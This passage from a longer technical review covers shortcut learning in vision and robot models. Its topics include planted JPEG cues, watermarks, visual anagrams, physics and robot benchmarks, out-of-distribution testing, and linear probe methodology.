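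This comparison is weak evidence because the two datasets differ in many ways besides V, and V is above zero by chance when classes have few images. When labels are unrelated, V is roughly one over the square root of the number of images per class, which is about 0.03 for the standard ImageNet and more for the larger version. Part of the difference between 0.047 and 0.067 may therefore be an artefact of the number of images per class.

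The planted experiment avoids the problem. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels (75 to 95 in steps of two) with two ways of storing colour. They assigned each ImageNet class one setting at random, then gave each training image its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V is then about equal to p, so they could set the link between class and setting to any strength from none to complete. Even a complete link is a modest cue on its own, because 1,000 classes share 22 settings, which leaves about 45 candidate classes per setting.

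They trained a ResNet-50 at each of several values of p and measured three things. A linear probe showed how readable the traces were. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a photograph by the training photographs most similar to it, showed how well the representation separated objects. The third measurement, which they call distraction, tests whether the traces influence predictions. For every test photograph, they compared two arrangements of the training photographs. In one, only photographs of the right class shared the test photograph's JPEG setting. In the other, only photographs of wrong classes shared it. An encoder that ignored compression would score the same in both, so the difference in accuracy measures the influence of compression. For cameras, they used the photograph pairs from the earlier study in a similar way.

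As p rose, the JPEG setting became more readable and the distraction grew. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed when the link was weak but fell when it was strong. Accuracy on test photographs with the same planted link went up, so a researcher who tested only on data from the same source would have rated the most compromised network as the best.

At p = 0 the probe did little better than chance, and worse than it did on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary ImageNet already contains a usable link. They may be right, but randomly recompressing every image could also teach a network to ignore compression, whatever link existed before.

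The probe could easily read the JPEG setting after the first two of the network's five blocks, whether or not the training data contained a planted link. In the deepest blocks, the setting became harder to read in the ordinary network but even easier to read in a network with a strong planted link. The networks therefore differed in whether their later blocks discarded the JPEG trace. Tying every image of some classes to a JPEG setting had a stronger effect than tying some images of every class. If this carries over to storms, a model could be more likely to rely on a cloud pattern that is very reliable for moderate storms and useless for intense ones than on one that is fairly reliable for all storms.

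Planting a link to JPEG settings also made other properties easier to read from the network, including the amount of resizing, the camera's make and the aperture. The network had apparently become sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general.

### Camera settings and captions in LAION

Camera settings are fixed once a photo is taken, so Stojnić and colleagues selected images instead of altering them. They started from about 40 million LAION images that still had their camera data and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, in which the link between topic and camera settings was V = 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, which strengthened the link to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which weakened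 it to 0.166.

CLIP-style networks trained on the stronger subset consistently showed more distraction by the camera, and those trained on the weaker subset tended to show less. Object recognition was best after training on the weaker subset and worst after training on the stronger one. The probe results were less clear. This comparison is less controlled than the JPEG experiment because the three subsets contain different pictures, but it extends the finding to training on captions, without supervised labels.

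### Two ways to reduce the sensitivity

The same team tested two remedies on the natural links, without planting anything. The first is to alter the training images with random changes of colour, blurring and conversion to grey. The second works on a finished encoder. It adds a linear layer on top and trains the layer against a classifier that tries to read the JPEG setting from its output. The layer's training rewards it for leaving the classifier with uniform guesses, for moving apart images that share a setting, and for staying close to the original representation. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, in percentages and percentage points, were:

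| Remedy | JPEG setting read by a probe (chance 17%) | Object accuracy | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

With both remedies, the distraction by JPEG nearly disappears, although a probe can still predict the JPEG setting well above chance. Object accuracy falls by 1.7 points. The added layer was trained only on JPEG labels, yet it also reduced the distraction by resizing and by the camera.

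The added layer consistently reduced the sensitivity of pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It often improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of picture too, especially for the encoders that had been most sensitive. It sometimes hurt DINOv2, which had little sensitivity to remove. Altering the training images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Suppressing camera traces can't explain the whole gain, because a network trained on grey pictures should handle sketches better anyway.

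### Watermarks and misleading backgrounds

Changing the test images takes much less computation than retraining, and it works on models whose training data are secret. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identified a cue suited to this kind of test in ImageNet's "carton" class, which contains cardboard boxes. Many of the class's training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% for all classes.

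The team overlaid every validation photograph with a transparent watermark that repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" several times. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. On average across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. Versions of CLIP with no ImageNet training still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because LAION also contains watermarked pictures of cartons.

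The accuracy gain on cartons is better evidence of a watermark shortcut than the overall loss, because a watermark in the middle of a picture also covers part of the object. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7. In the original CLIP, the probability rose by 0.01 points and accuracy fell by 4.4, so most of CLIP's loss must have a cause other than a preference for cartons. CLIP's 12-point gain on cartons amounts to six pictures, because each class has 50 validation photographs.

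Li and colleagues also planted two cues at once. They pasted cars onto backgrounds, with another object beside each car, and trained networks to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of the cars had a matching background (an alley or a forest road) and 95% had a matching object (a fireplug or a cow). The two cues were independent, so both were misleading for only 0.25% of the cars. The table gives accuracies calculated from the gaps they report.

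| Training | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced for the object only | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced for the background only | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Separate classifier for each change | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With standard training, either misleading cue alone lowers accuracy by 11 to 15 points. When both mislead, the model usually follows them instead of the car, and accuracy falls below chance. "Balanced" means that the researchers discarded training images until the labelled cue no longer predicted the answer. Balancing for the object removed the model's reliance on it, but accuracy on cars with a misleading background dropped from 82% to 33%. The paper's title refers to this effect, in which suppressing one shortcut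 can strengthen another. Balancing for both cues avoids the effect but leaves very few images to train on. The researchers' own method, in the last row, trains one final classifier on each kind of altered image and combines the classifiers according to which alteration a test image seems to have. It therefore helps only with cues that somebody has already identified.

The amplification was much weaker on real photographs. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. The argument depends mainly on the car experiment.

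Stojnić and colleagues point out that their result contradicts this one, because suppressing JPEG traces also reduced the influence of resizing and of the camera. The kind of cue probably explains the difference. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave marks in fine pixel detail, so a network that stops using such detail loses all three cues. A background and a fireplug have little in common, so a network that can't use one can still use the other. If so, removing one cue can make a network rely either more or less on others, and researchers should measure the remaining cues again afterwards.

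### Keeping the parts and changing the whole

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make visual anagrams. Each is a set of 16 square pieces that forms one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, a model has to use their arrangement to tell the pictures apart and can't rely on local texture alone.

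A model scores on a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed 1.2% of the time. Among the 86 networks the team tested, two of similar size had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but very different scores on the anagrams. One, trained on class labels, scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 23.6% on the anagrams. The other, a SigLIP model trained on image–text pairs, scored 75.0% and 77.8%. DINOv2 models were also near the top on the anagrams. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of the parts.

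Rearranging the pieces could create new local clues where they meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that see only small patches of an image. BagNets score up to 61% on ordinary photographs but at most 5.5% on the anagrams, so clues at the joins aren't enough to classify the anagrams well. They also stopped each patch in a DINOv2 model from using information from more than one or two patches away. Doing this in the middle layers greatly lowered the anagram score, while blocking the nearby patches instead made almost no difference.

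An older test shows networks pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and counts how often they classify by shape. A network can score well on it just by becoming worse at recognizing texture. Training on pictures with scrambled textures raises the older score, but it had little or no effect on the anagram score. The anagram test also has limits. Its images are generated paintings on grey backgrounds, and its published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, so it apparently uses about 72 pairs. That is enough to establish a difference between 24% and 78%, but not a difference of a few points.

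### Hiding the evidence

If a model gives the right answer for the right reason, hiding the relevant part of the image should change the answer. For a chest X-ray, one could cover the diseased area of the lung and see whether the model still reports the disease. If it does, it must be relying on something else, such as the hospital marks in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Ramos and colleagues applied this logic in reverse, covering the object to show that the camera's trace was elsewhere.

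If covering the lung leaves the model's answer unchanged, that does not always mean the model used a shortcut, because disease can affect parts of the image outside the covered area. A changed answer does not rule out a shortcut either, because a grey rectangle over a lung is unfamiliar and may disrupt any model's output. A fair test also covers an irrelevant area of the same size and compares the two effects.

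### Physical violations made in two ways

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a picture obeys physics, whereas the experiments described above asked them to name an object. It uses 500 simple rendered scenes of spheres, boxes and similar shapes in a room. Each scene has one correct version and ten versions with a violation, such as a missing shadow, an object floating above the floor, or a mirror that reflects the wrong thing. A model has to choose among eleven labels, "clean" and the ten violations.

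A model might do this by having learned how shadows fall, or by detecting marks left by the editing. The benchmark separates these possibilities with two shifted test sets. The appearance shift uses new shapes, materials and lighting but creates violations the same way as in training. The intervention shift uses scenes like those in training but creates violations differently. For example, the researchers can make a shadow fall in the wrong direction by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering, and the training set includes only one of these methods. A model that has learned how shadows work should perform almost as well when the method changes.

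The main score is the macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of its images that the model finds with the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and the macro-F1 averages this over the eleven labels. Three small open models that can discuss images scored 64.0%, 66.0% and 67.8% on new scenes of the familiar kind, after training that left their visual encoders frozen. People scored 82.0% on a sample of 220 images. For one model, LLaVA-1.5, Esfahani and colleagues also report the shifts:

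| Test set | Naming the violation (macro-F1) | Violation or clean (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of scene | 64.0 | 94.8 |
| Appearance shift | 52.4 | 86.7 |
| Intervention shift | 40.8 | 77.9 |

The error margins are below three points, so the drops are real. Changing the method caused twice as large a drop as changing the appearance, which suggests that the model relied heavily on traces of the editing. The team matched the size and strength of the violations across methods to keep the difficulty similar. But they give no human scores for the shifted sets, so some of the new violations may be harder to see. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its result may not hold for stronger models.

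In an earlier trial with 150 images per label, the model never gave the correct label to an object that wrongly hides another one in front of it, or to a shadow that doesn't match the lighting on its object. According to Esfahani and colleagues, it mistook the first for floating objects and the second for shadows in the wrong direction. Their scores for the separate labels do not fit this explanation. The model's F1 for floating objects was 0.997, but it could not have exceeded about 0.67 if the model had also given that label to 150 other images. It is therefore unclear which labels the model gave to these two kinds of image.

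In the same trial, the model found 98% of the missing contact shadows, the thin dark lines where objects touch the floor, but this high score may be misleading. The researchers note that removing a contact shadow can leave a bright rim, so the model may have learned to find the rim instead.

### Instruction against visual cue in robots

Robots allow an unusually direct test because one can watch which task they perform. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model that had learned one task from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When it was given the instruction for the second task from viewpoint A, it performed the first task. In a simulator, three other models were asked to put a spoon on a towel, but all of them picked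 up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of their training data.

They blame the way researchers assemble robot data, from many small collections that each have their own room, camera and tasks. Suppose that two such collections share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that within each one the task and the viewpoint are independent. The link between task and viewpoint in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

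4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of tasks and of viewpoints in both collections. With a single task and viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is complete. With eight equally common tasks and eight viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. Nobody planted this cue, and no single collection contains it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) tests this example systematically. The researchers trained several models on two tasks, each with its own viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints and measured how often the robot did what the instruction asked and how often it attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint. When the viewpoints differed greatly, the model π0 succeeded 70% of the time with the familiar combinations. After the swap it never succeeded, and it attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a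 much smaller model, succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials but never attempted the wrong task. π0 was following the viewpoint, while SmolVLA had trouble with the unfamiliar combination, so a low score under a shift is not enough to diagnose a shortcut.

The models had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Replacing the pretrained vision-language part of SmolVLA with its predecessor raised the rate at which it did the wrong task from 0% to 45%, though results varied widely between training runs. The team also blocked the flow of information to the movement output, one source and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the output towards the task linked to the viewpoint in every model they examined. The instruction corrected this in SmolVLA's later layers, but in the models more prone to the shortcut its effect was weak or went in the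 wrong direction.

Their remedy resembles the layer that Stojnić and colleagues added. During training, a classifier predicts the task from the visual features, and the visual part of the model learns to make those predictions less accurate. For π0, success in the swapped trials rose from 0% to 48% and the rate of performing the wrong task fell from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on familiar combinations. A newer version, π0.5, improved in two of three training runs. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the strength of the remedy partly by its success in swapped trials. A probe could still predict the task from the visual features afterwards, so the remedy changed what information the model used without removing the task information.

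A real robot had to place a cup on the left or the right. The version of SmolVLA with the older component was trained with green cups going right and purple cups going left. With the colours swapped, it followed the colour in 17.5% of trials. When the purple cups also came with a blue towel in the background, it followed the cues in all the swapped trials. Each condition had a single training run and 40 swapped trials, but the change from 17.5% to 100% is too large to be due to chance in the trials.

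### Cues that nobody planted

When researchers randomly assign a JPEG setting to each class, nothing else about the class can explain why the network comes to depend on that setting. The result applies only to that cue at the strength tested. In the ImageNet experiment, ordinary accuracy fell only when the link between compression and class was far stronger than it naturally is. The experiment therefore shows that networks can exploit compression, but not how much accuracy they lose by doing so in practice.

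Showing that a network doesn't rely on one cue gives little evidence about the others. The watermark on the cartons had been in one of the field's most studied image collections for years before Li and colleagues reported it. Stojnić and colleagues tried to start with clean data by training networks on generated images, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real photographs, perhaps because the image generator had reproduced traces of such processing from its own training data.

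The results of changing a cue are harder to interpret when the model predicts a physical quantity instead of an object class. A car on a different background is still a car, so the correct label is known. But if researchers make the eye rounder in a satellite image of a 940 hPa storm, nobody knows what pressure the edited storm should have, because the eye's shape is partly a result of the pressure. Planting works for cues known to be irrelevant, such as compression or the make of the satellite. To test features that the physical state influences, researchers need either a simulator that produces an image consistent with each state or real storms observed under different conditions.

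## Tests on data from other sources, and why a high score can mislead

When researchers can't edit the physical state behind an image, they can still test a model on real images from another hospital, region, instrument or weather agency. A rule based on anatomy or physics should still work on those images, while a rule based on features peculiar to the original source should fail. These tests take little work when the data already exist, and they expose a model to many real differences at once. But they reveal a shortcut only if the link between the cue the model uses and the correct answer changes from one source to the other.

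### When a new source can expose a shortcut

Suppose that a cue agrees with the correct label in 95% of the training images. One model uses only the cue. Another uses only the structure that determines the label, and it is right 90% of the time everywhere because the structure is hard to read. A third model follows the cue on a random half of the images and the structure on the rest. Their scores depend on how often the cue agrees with the label:

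| Source | Cue agrees | Cue only | Half and half | Structure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Hospital A | 93% | 93% | 91.5% | 90% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

At hospital A, the cue-only model is the best of the three and scores only two points less than it did in training. A researcher who tested it there would probably conclude that it generalises well. At hospital B, the order reverses. The cue-only model falls behind when the cue's agreement with the label drops below 90%, the accuracy of the structure-only model. If the structure were harder to read and the structure-only model scored 80%, the agreement would have to drop below 80%. The harder the structure is to read, the more the cue has to change before the test favours the sounder model.

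New images can look unfamiliar while the link between a cue and the label stays the same. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the new data have features the training data lacked, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. A noisier scanner mainly causes diversity shift. It might lower the structure-only model from 90% to 80% and leave the cue-only model at 93%, which would make the sounder model look worse.

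Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, is the standard artificial example of a correlation shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images. Colour predicts the label well in two groups, but the correlation is reversed in the third. The standard methods scored well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding another group in which colour predicted the label fairly well left a large gap between the worst score and the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the added group had the reversed correlation.

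*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result on clinical data with a planted cue. Models with standard training did worse than chance when a very strong cue reversed. Training methods meant to resist such cues did better, but still did much worse than a model trained without the planted cue.

Data from a new hospital sometimes happens to include the change needed to expose a shortcut. The trade outlet ITNonline reported on a team that rebuilt the kind of X-ray dataset used in published work on COVID-19 detection. In such a dataset, an image's source could reveal the diagnosis. The team's models did well on held-out images from the same dataset, but their accuracy halved on images meant to represent new hospital systems.

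### Accuracy on the line

Most tests on new sources have given more reassuring results. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including variants of ImageNet and satellite images. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, and many took it to mean that shortcuts rarely cause harm in practice.

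The three-hospital example shows why that doesn't follow. If a model follows the cue on a share m of the images, it scores 90 + 5m at the training hospital and 90 + 3m at hospital A. The score at hospital A rises 0.6 points for each extra point at the training hospital, so the models lie on a rising line even though the higher-scoring ones rely more on the shortcut. At hospital B the score is 90 − 40m, which falls eight points for each extra point at the training hospital.

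Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition more simply: in the shifted data, the non-causal correlation must either reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore call a benchmark misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts if it still shows accuracy on the line, as most of the leading datasets they checked do.

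Researchers can apply this criterion without knowing the cue. They train a range of models, plot the models' scores on the two sources against each other and look for a rising line. If the points form one, the benchmark may still be a fair test of blur, noise or new subjects, but it's a poor way to choose the model that relies least on shortcuts. The absence of a line is weaker evidence, because noisy labels or a small test set can also scatter the points.

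The same researchers suggest improving benchmarks by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change the usual correlations without anyone planning it. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on their work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they also warn against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide the one dataset that would have exposed the problem.

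### What a pooled score hides

Averaging within a single dataset can also hide a shortcut. Of 1,000 images from hospital A, the cue is wrong on 70. The cue-only model gets none of those right, while the structure-only model gets about 63 right if its errors are unrelated to the cue. Scoring the 70 images separately would reveal the shortcut without data from hospital B, but the researcher has to know which images they are.

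In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for such images without knowing the cue. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for a group of examples, of a chosen size, on which the models that did best on familiar data tended to do worst. To check the group, they measured the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the group again, using models that were not used in the search.

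For chest X-rays, they trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. Over the whole fifth collection, accuracy on familiar and shifted images had a correlation of 0.86 across models. Within a selected group of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the collection, it was −0.60. The table gives the largest group in each image dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Shifted images | Total | Largest group with a negative correlation |
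|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tissue slides, first unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Tissue slides, second unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Photographs from another object collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| Sketches of everyday objects | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation stayed positive in random groups of the same size but was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The selected wildlife pictures tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. The others were more like the training pictures, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

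The search finds images on which better models do worse, but it doesn't show why. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to shortcuts, but wrong labels could also produce it. If a healthy chest X-ray is mislabelled "finding", better models will more often classify it as healthy and be marked wrong. The check on the hardest images makes random labelling errors a less likely explanation, but hospitals may also differ systematically in how they label images. The selected groups are best treated as images to examine.

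General vision-language models used without further training gave a different result. Their correlations on the selected images were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The team warns against reading this as robustness, because the models may have been trained on both sets of images or on neither. The same problem affects any test of a frozen foundation model. A hospital's published images can be in the encoder's training data even if the readout was not trained on any images from that hospital.

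### Shortcuts that both datasets share

A new dataset may also contain the same shortcut as the old one. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using question answering, where a model finds the answer in a passage of text. Earlier research had identified shortcuts in this task, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question. The 2025 results are about language, but the method would also work for images with known cues.

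For each of five shortcuts, they divided ordinary test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. The relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second measured a model's reliance on the shortcut. They ranked the models by average reliance, and again by their scores on five other datasets used as shifted tests. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

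Among the shifted datasets, TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking, with τ just over 0.8. The ordinary test, on questions from the same source as the training data, reached 0.70, while the shifted datasets SearchQA and NaturalQuestions reached only 0.25 and 0.09. The published values suggest that about ten models were compared, so small differences in τ mean little, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.09 is probably real. Even a dataset with good overall agreement could rank the wrong model first. NewsQA reached 0.75, yet choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean 23% more reliance on shortcuts.

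Štefánik and colleagues then trained a new model on each of the shifted datasets. All of them relied on the same kinds of shortcut to some extent, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as a model trained on the original data. Yet TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing the shortcuts, so a dataset can be a good test for shortcuts even if models trained on it learn them. The researchers could not fully explain this result. They suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions made those tests measure how well a model handles the format.

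### Unusual backgrounds and CLIP

A test can also miss a model's shortcuts because it was designed for other models. Wang, Lin and Chen (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, pointed out that earlier test sets targeted the shortcuts of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP had looked comparatively robust on those test sets. Their own test set, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals against common backgrounds and against plausible but unusual ones. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, but that ImageNet models were little affected. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

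Later work questioned whether the background was responsible. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. If the background caused the whole gap, isolating the animal should have closed it. The gap hardly changed for two CLIP models, remaining about 10 points for one and 6 for the other. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the gap to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species. For example, an animal in an unusual place may also be further from the camera, and comparing natural photographs can't separate the effects of place and distance. The paper introduces a test set that varies these factors systematically.

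*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading visual correlations than linear classifiers, but worse with ambiguous words (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) and with text in images. The two tests use different cues, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the CounterAnimal result.

### Tissue slides and other textures

Many scientific images have no central object. In a tissue slide, the evidence is a fine pattern spread across the whole image. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such images by separating them into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are the fine detail. They removed more and more of the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, training a new ResNet-50 each time.

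Accuracy rose by up to 10% on tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces, and on detecting AI-generated pictures. It rose by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects. The networks had apparently been using broad features such as shading when fine detail was a better guide. The study also includes galaxies and land cover, where shape matters as well as texture.

The researchers then altered the test images. Light fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%. Removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blurring, which mostly changes high frequencies, made little difference to the original networks because they hardly used the fine detail, so testing only with blur would have made them look robust.

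Some of the gain may come from removing the lowest frequencies evening out the lighting, which could make the task easier even if the lighting had no link with the labels. Şirin and colleagues count a feature as a low-frequency shortcut when the network depends heavily on low frequencies and improves without them. This definition is broader than one limited to cues that stop matching the correct answer. Their test on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds is closer to the narrower definition, and it showed gains of 8% and 4% in the two main examples.

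They also fitted linear readouts to five frozen foundation models, including DINOv3 and two models made for tissue slides, Hibou-L and CONCH. According to the study, such models can have the same weakness. Larger models can be less affected, but they take more compute to run and may still score well below a small network trained on images with the low frequencies removed.

This matters for tissue slides because hospitals use different stains and scanners, which affect the overall colour and brightness. If one hospital treats a larger share of advanced cancers, its colours become a cue for advanced cancer, much as the hospital was a cue for pneumonia in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues. Testing on another hospital's slides will expose this only if colour and diagnosis are related differently there. A better test would include early and advanced cancers from each hospital and report accuracy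 separately for each combination of hospital and stage.

### A general benchmark as a proxy for physics

Some evaluations are even less direct and use a general benchmark instead of a physics test. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions, simulates objects falling and colliding in them, and records the forces. It uses about 11,000 of the resulting video sequences to generate 141,000 four-choice questions. Some concern mass, density or collisions, and others concern size, position or what the camera can see.

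Across 41 vision-language models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with the average score on eight common-sense benchmarks. This might seem to justify using those benchmarks as a proxy for physical understanding. But the correlation varies a great deal by type of question:

| Questions | Correlation with common-sense benchmarks | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 45% |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.72 | 52% |
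| Viewpoint | 0.72 | 52% |
| Materials, including mass and density | 0.39 | 15% |
| Mechanics, including collisions | 0.36 | 13% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. By that measure, a common-sense score is a fair guide to how well a model judges positions and sizes, but a poor guide to how well it estimates density. No single benchmark had a correlation of 0.5 or more with the material and mechanics questions. Part of the difference is statistical, because the models' scores on materials and mechanics were closer together than their scores in other categories, which tends to lower a correlation. This narrow range also limits the common-sense benchmarks' usefulness as a proxy, since they spread out models that are nearly equal at physics.

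Cavada and colleagues also covered up the object that a question was about, and 12 of 31 models scored higher than before. These models could evidently answer some questions without seeing the object, perhaps because the usual mass of a board game is easy to guess from its name.

A separate experiment tested ten vision-only models. The team froze each encoder and trained a small decoder to predict the direction and strength of gravity at each pixel of an object. Gravity was always 9.81 m/s², its value on Earth, in training, but ranged from 0.98 to 20 m/s² in the shifted test. Errors in direction did not increase, but the test did not change the direction of gravity. Errors in strength increased for every model. For DINOv2, the error measure rose from 14.8 to 33.8.

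The encoders may still contain information about the strength of gravity. A video of a slowly falling object might produce a distinctive representation, but the decoder could not learn what it meant because gravity never varied in training. A fairer test of the encoders would train the decoder on several strengths of gravity and test it on others.

### When transfer is all a user needs

Tests on other sources measure how well a model works at those sources. A company that will use a model at three hospitals has good reason to test it there, and may not care how it would do elsewhere. At hospital A, the cue-only model gives 30 more correct answers per 1,000 images than the structure-only model. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the related view that a correlation which holds up in aggregate isn't spurious. That view is reasonable for a user who needs only the total number of correct answers,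 such as someone sorting another agency's archive of ordinary storms.

A high total score can still hide failures on the cases that matter most. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube. A model that detects only tubes finds those 80, and may do so at every hospital with similar practices. The 20 it misses are the untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis would be most useful. Testing at more hospitals would not reveal this unless the researchers scored the patients without tubes separately.

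A good result can also become outdated, because the link between cue and answer can change at a hospital where the model has already passed the test. The hospital might buy a new scanner or begin to treat a different group of patients. The cue-only model would then lose accuracy even though it hadn't changed, and the hospital would notice only if it kept checking the model's answers against later diagnoses.

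## Linear probes and the controls they need

Researchers use tests on data from other sources to evaluate a model's answers, and linear probes to examine its frozen representation. A probe's score also depends on the probe, the data and the scene, and even a network with random weights can score well. A high score therefore does not by itself show that the encoder has learned the quantity in question, although many researchers take it as evidence that it has.

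### Fitting a probe

Vision transformers, the type of network behind DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, produce a list of numbers for each small patch of an image. To test whether storm pressure can be read from such an encoder, a researcher first has to combine these lists. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of video models, averages them over space and time, a method called mean pooling. Averaging can dilute small features. A storm's eye that covers 4 of 196 patches contributes about 2% of the average. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines this problem by editing pictures. Editing the part that determined the answer changed readouts of the whole picture little, while editing only the background changed them a lot. A readout restricted to the relevant patches showed the opposite pattern.

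Next she divides the data into training and test sets. Two images of one storm taken half an hour apart are nearly identical, so if one goes into each set, the probe can get the pressure right by matching the test image to the training image. She therefore has to keep all images of a storm in the same set. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) applies this rule to video with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. All clips from one source video go into the same fifth.

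The usual way to fit the weights w and the constant b is ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

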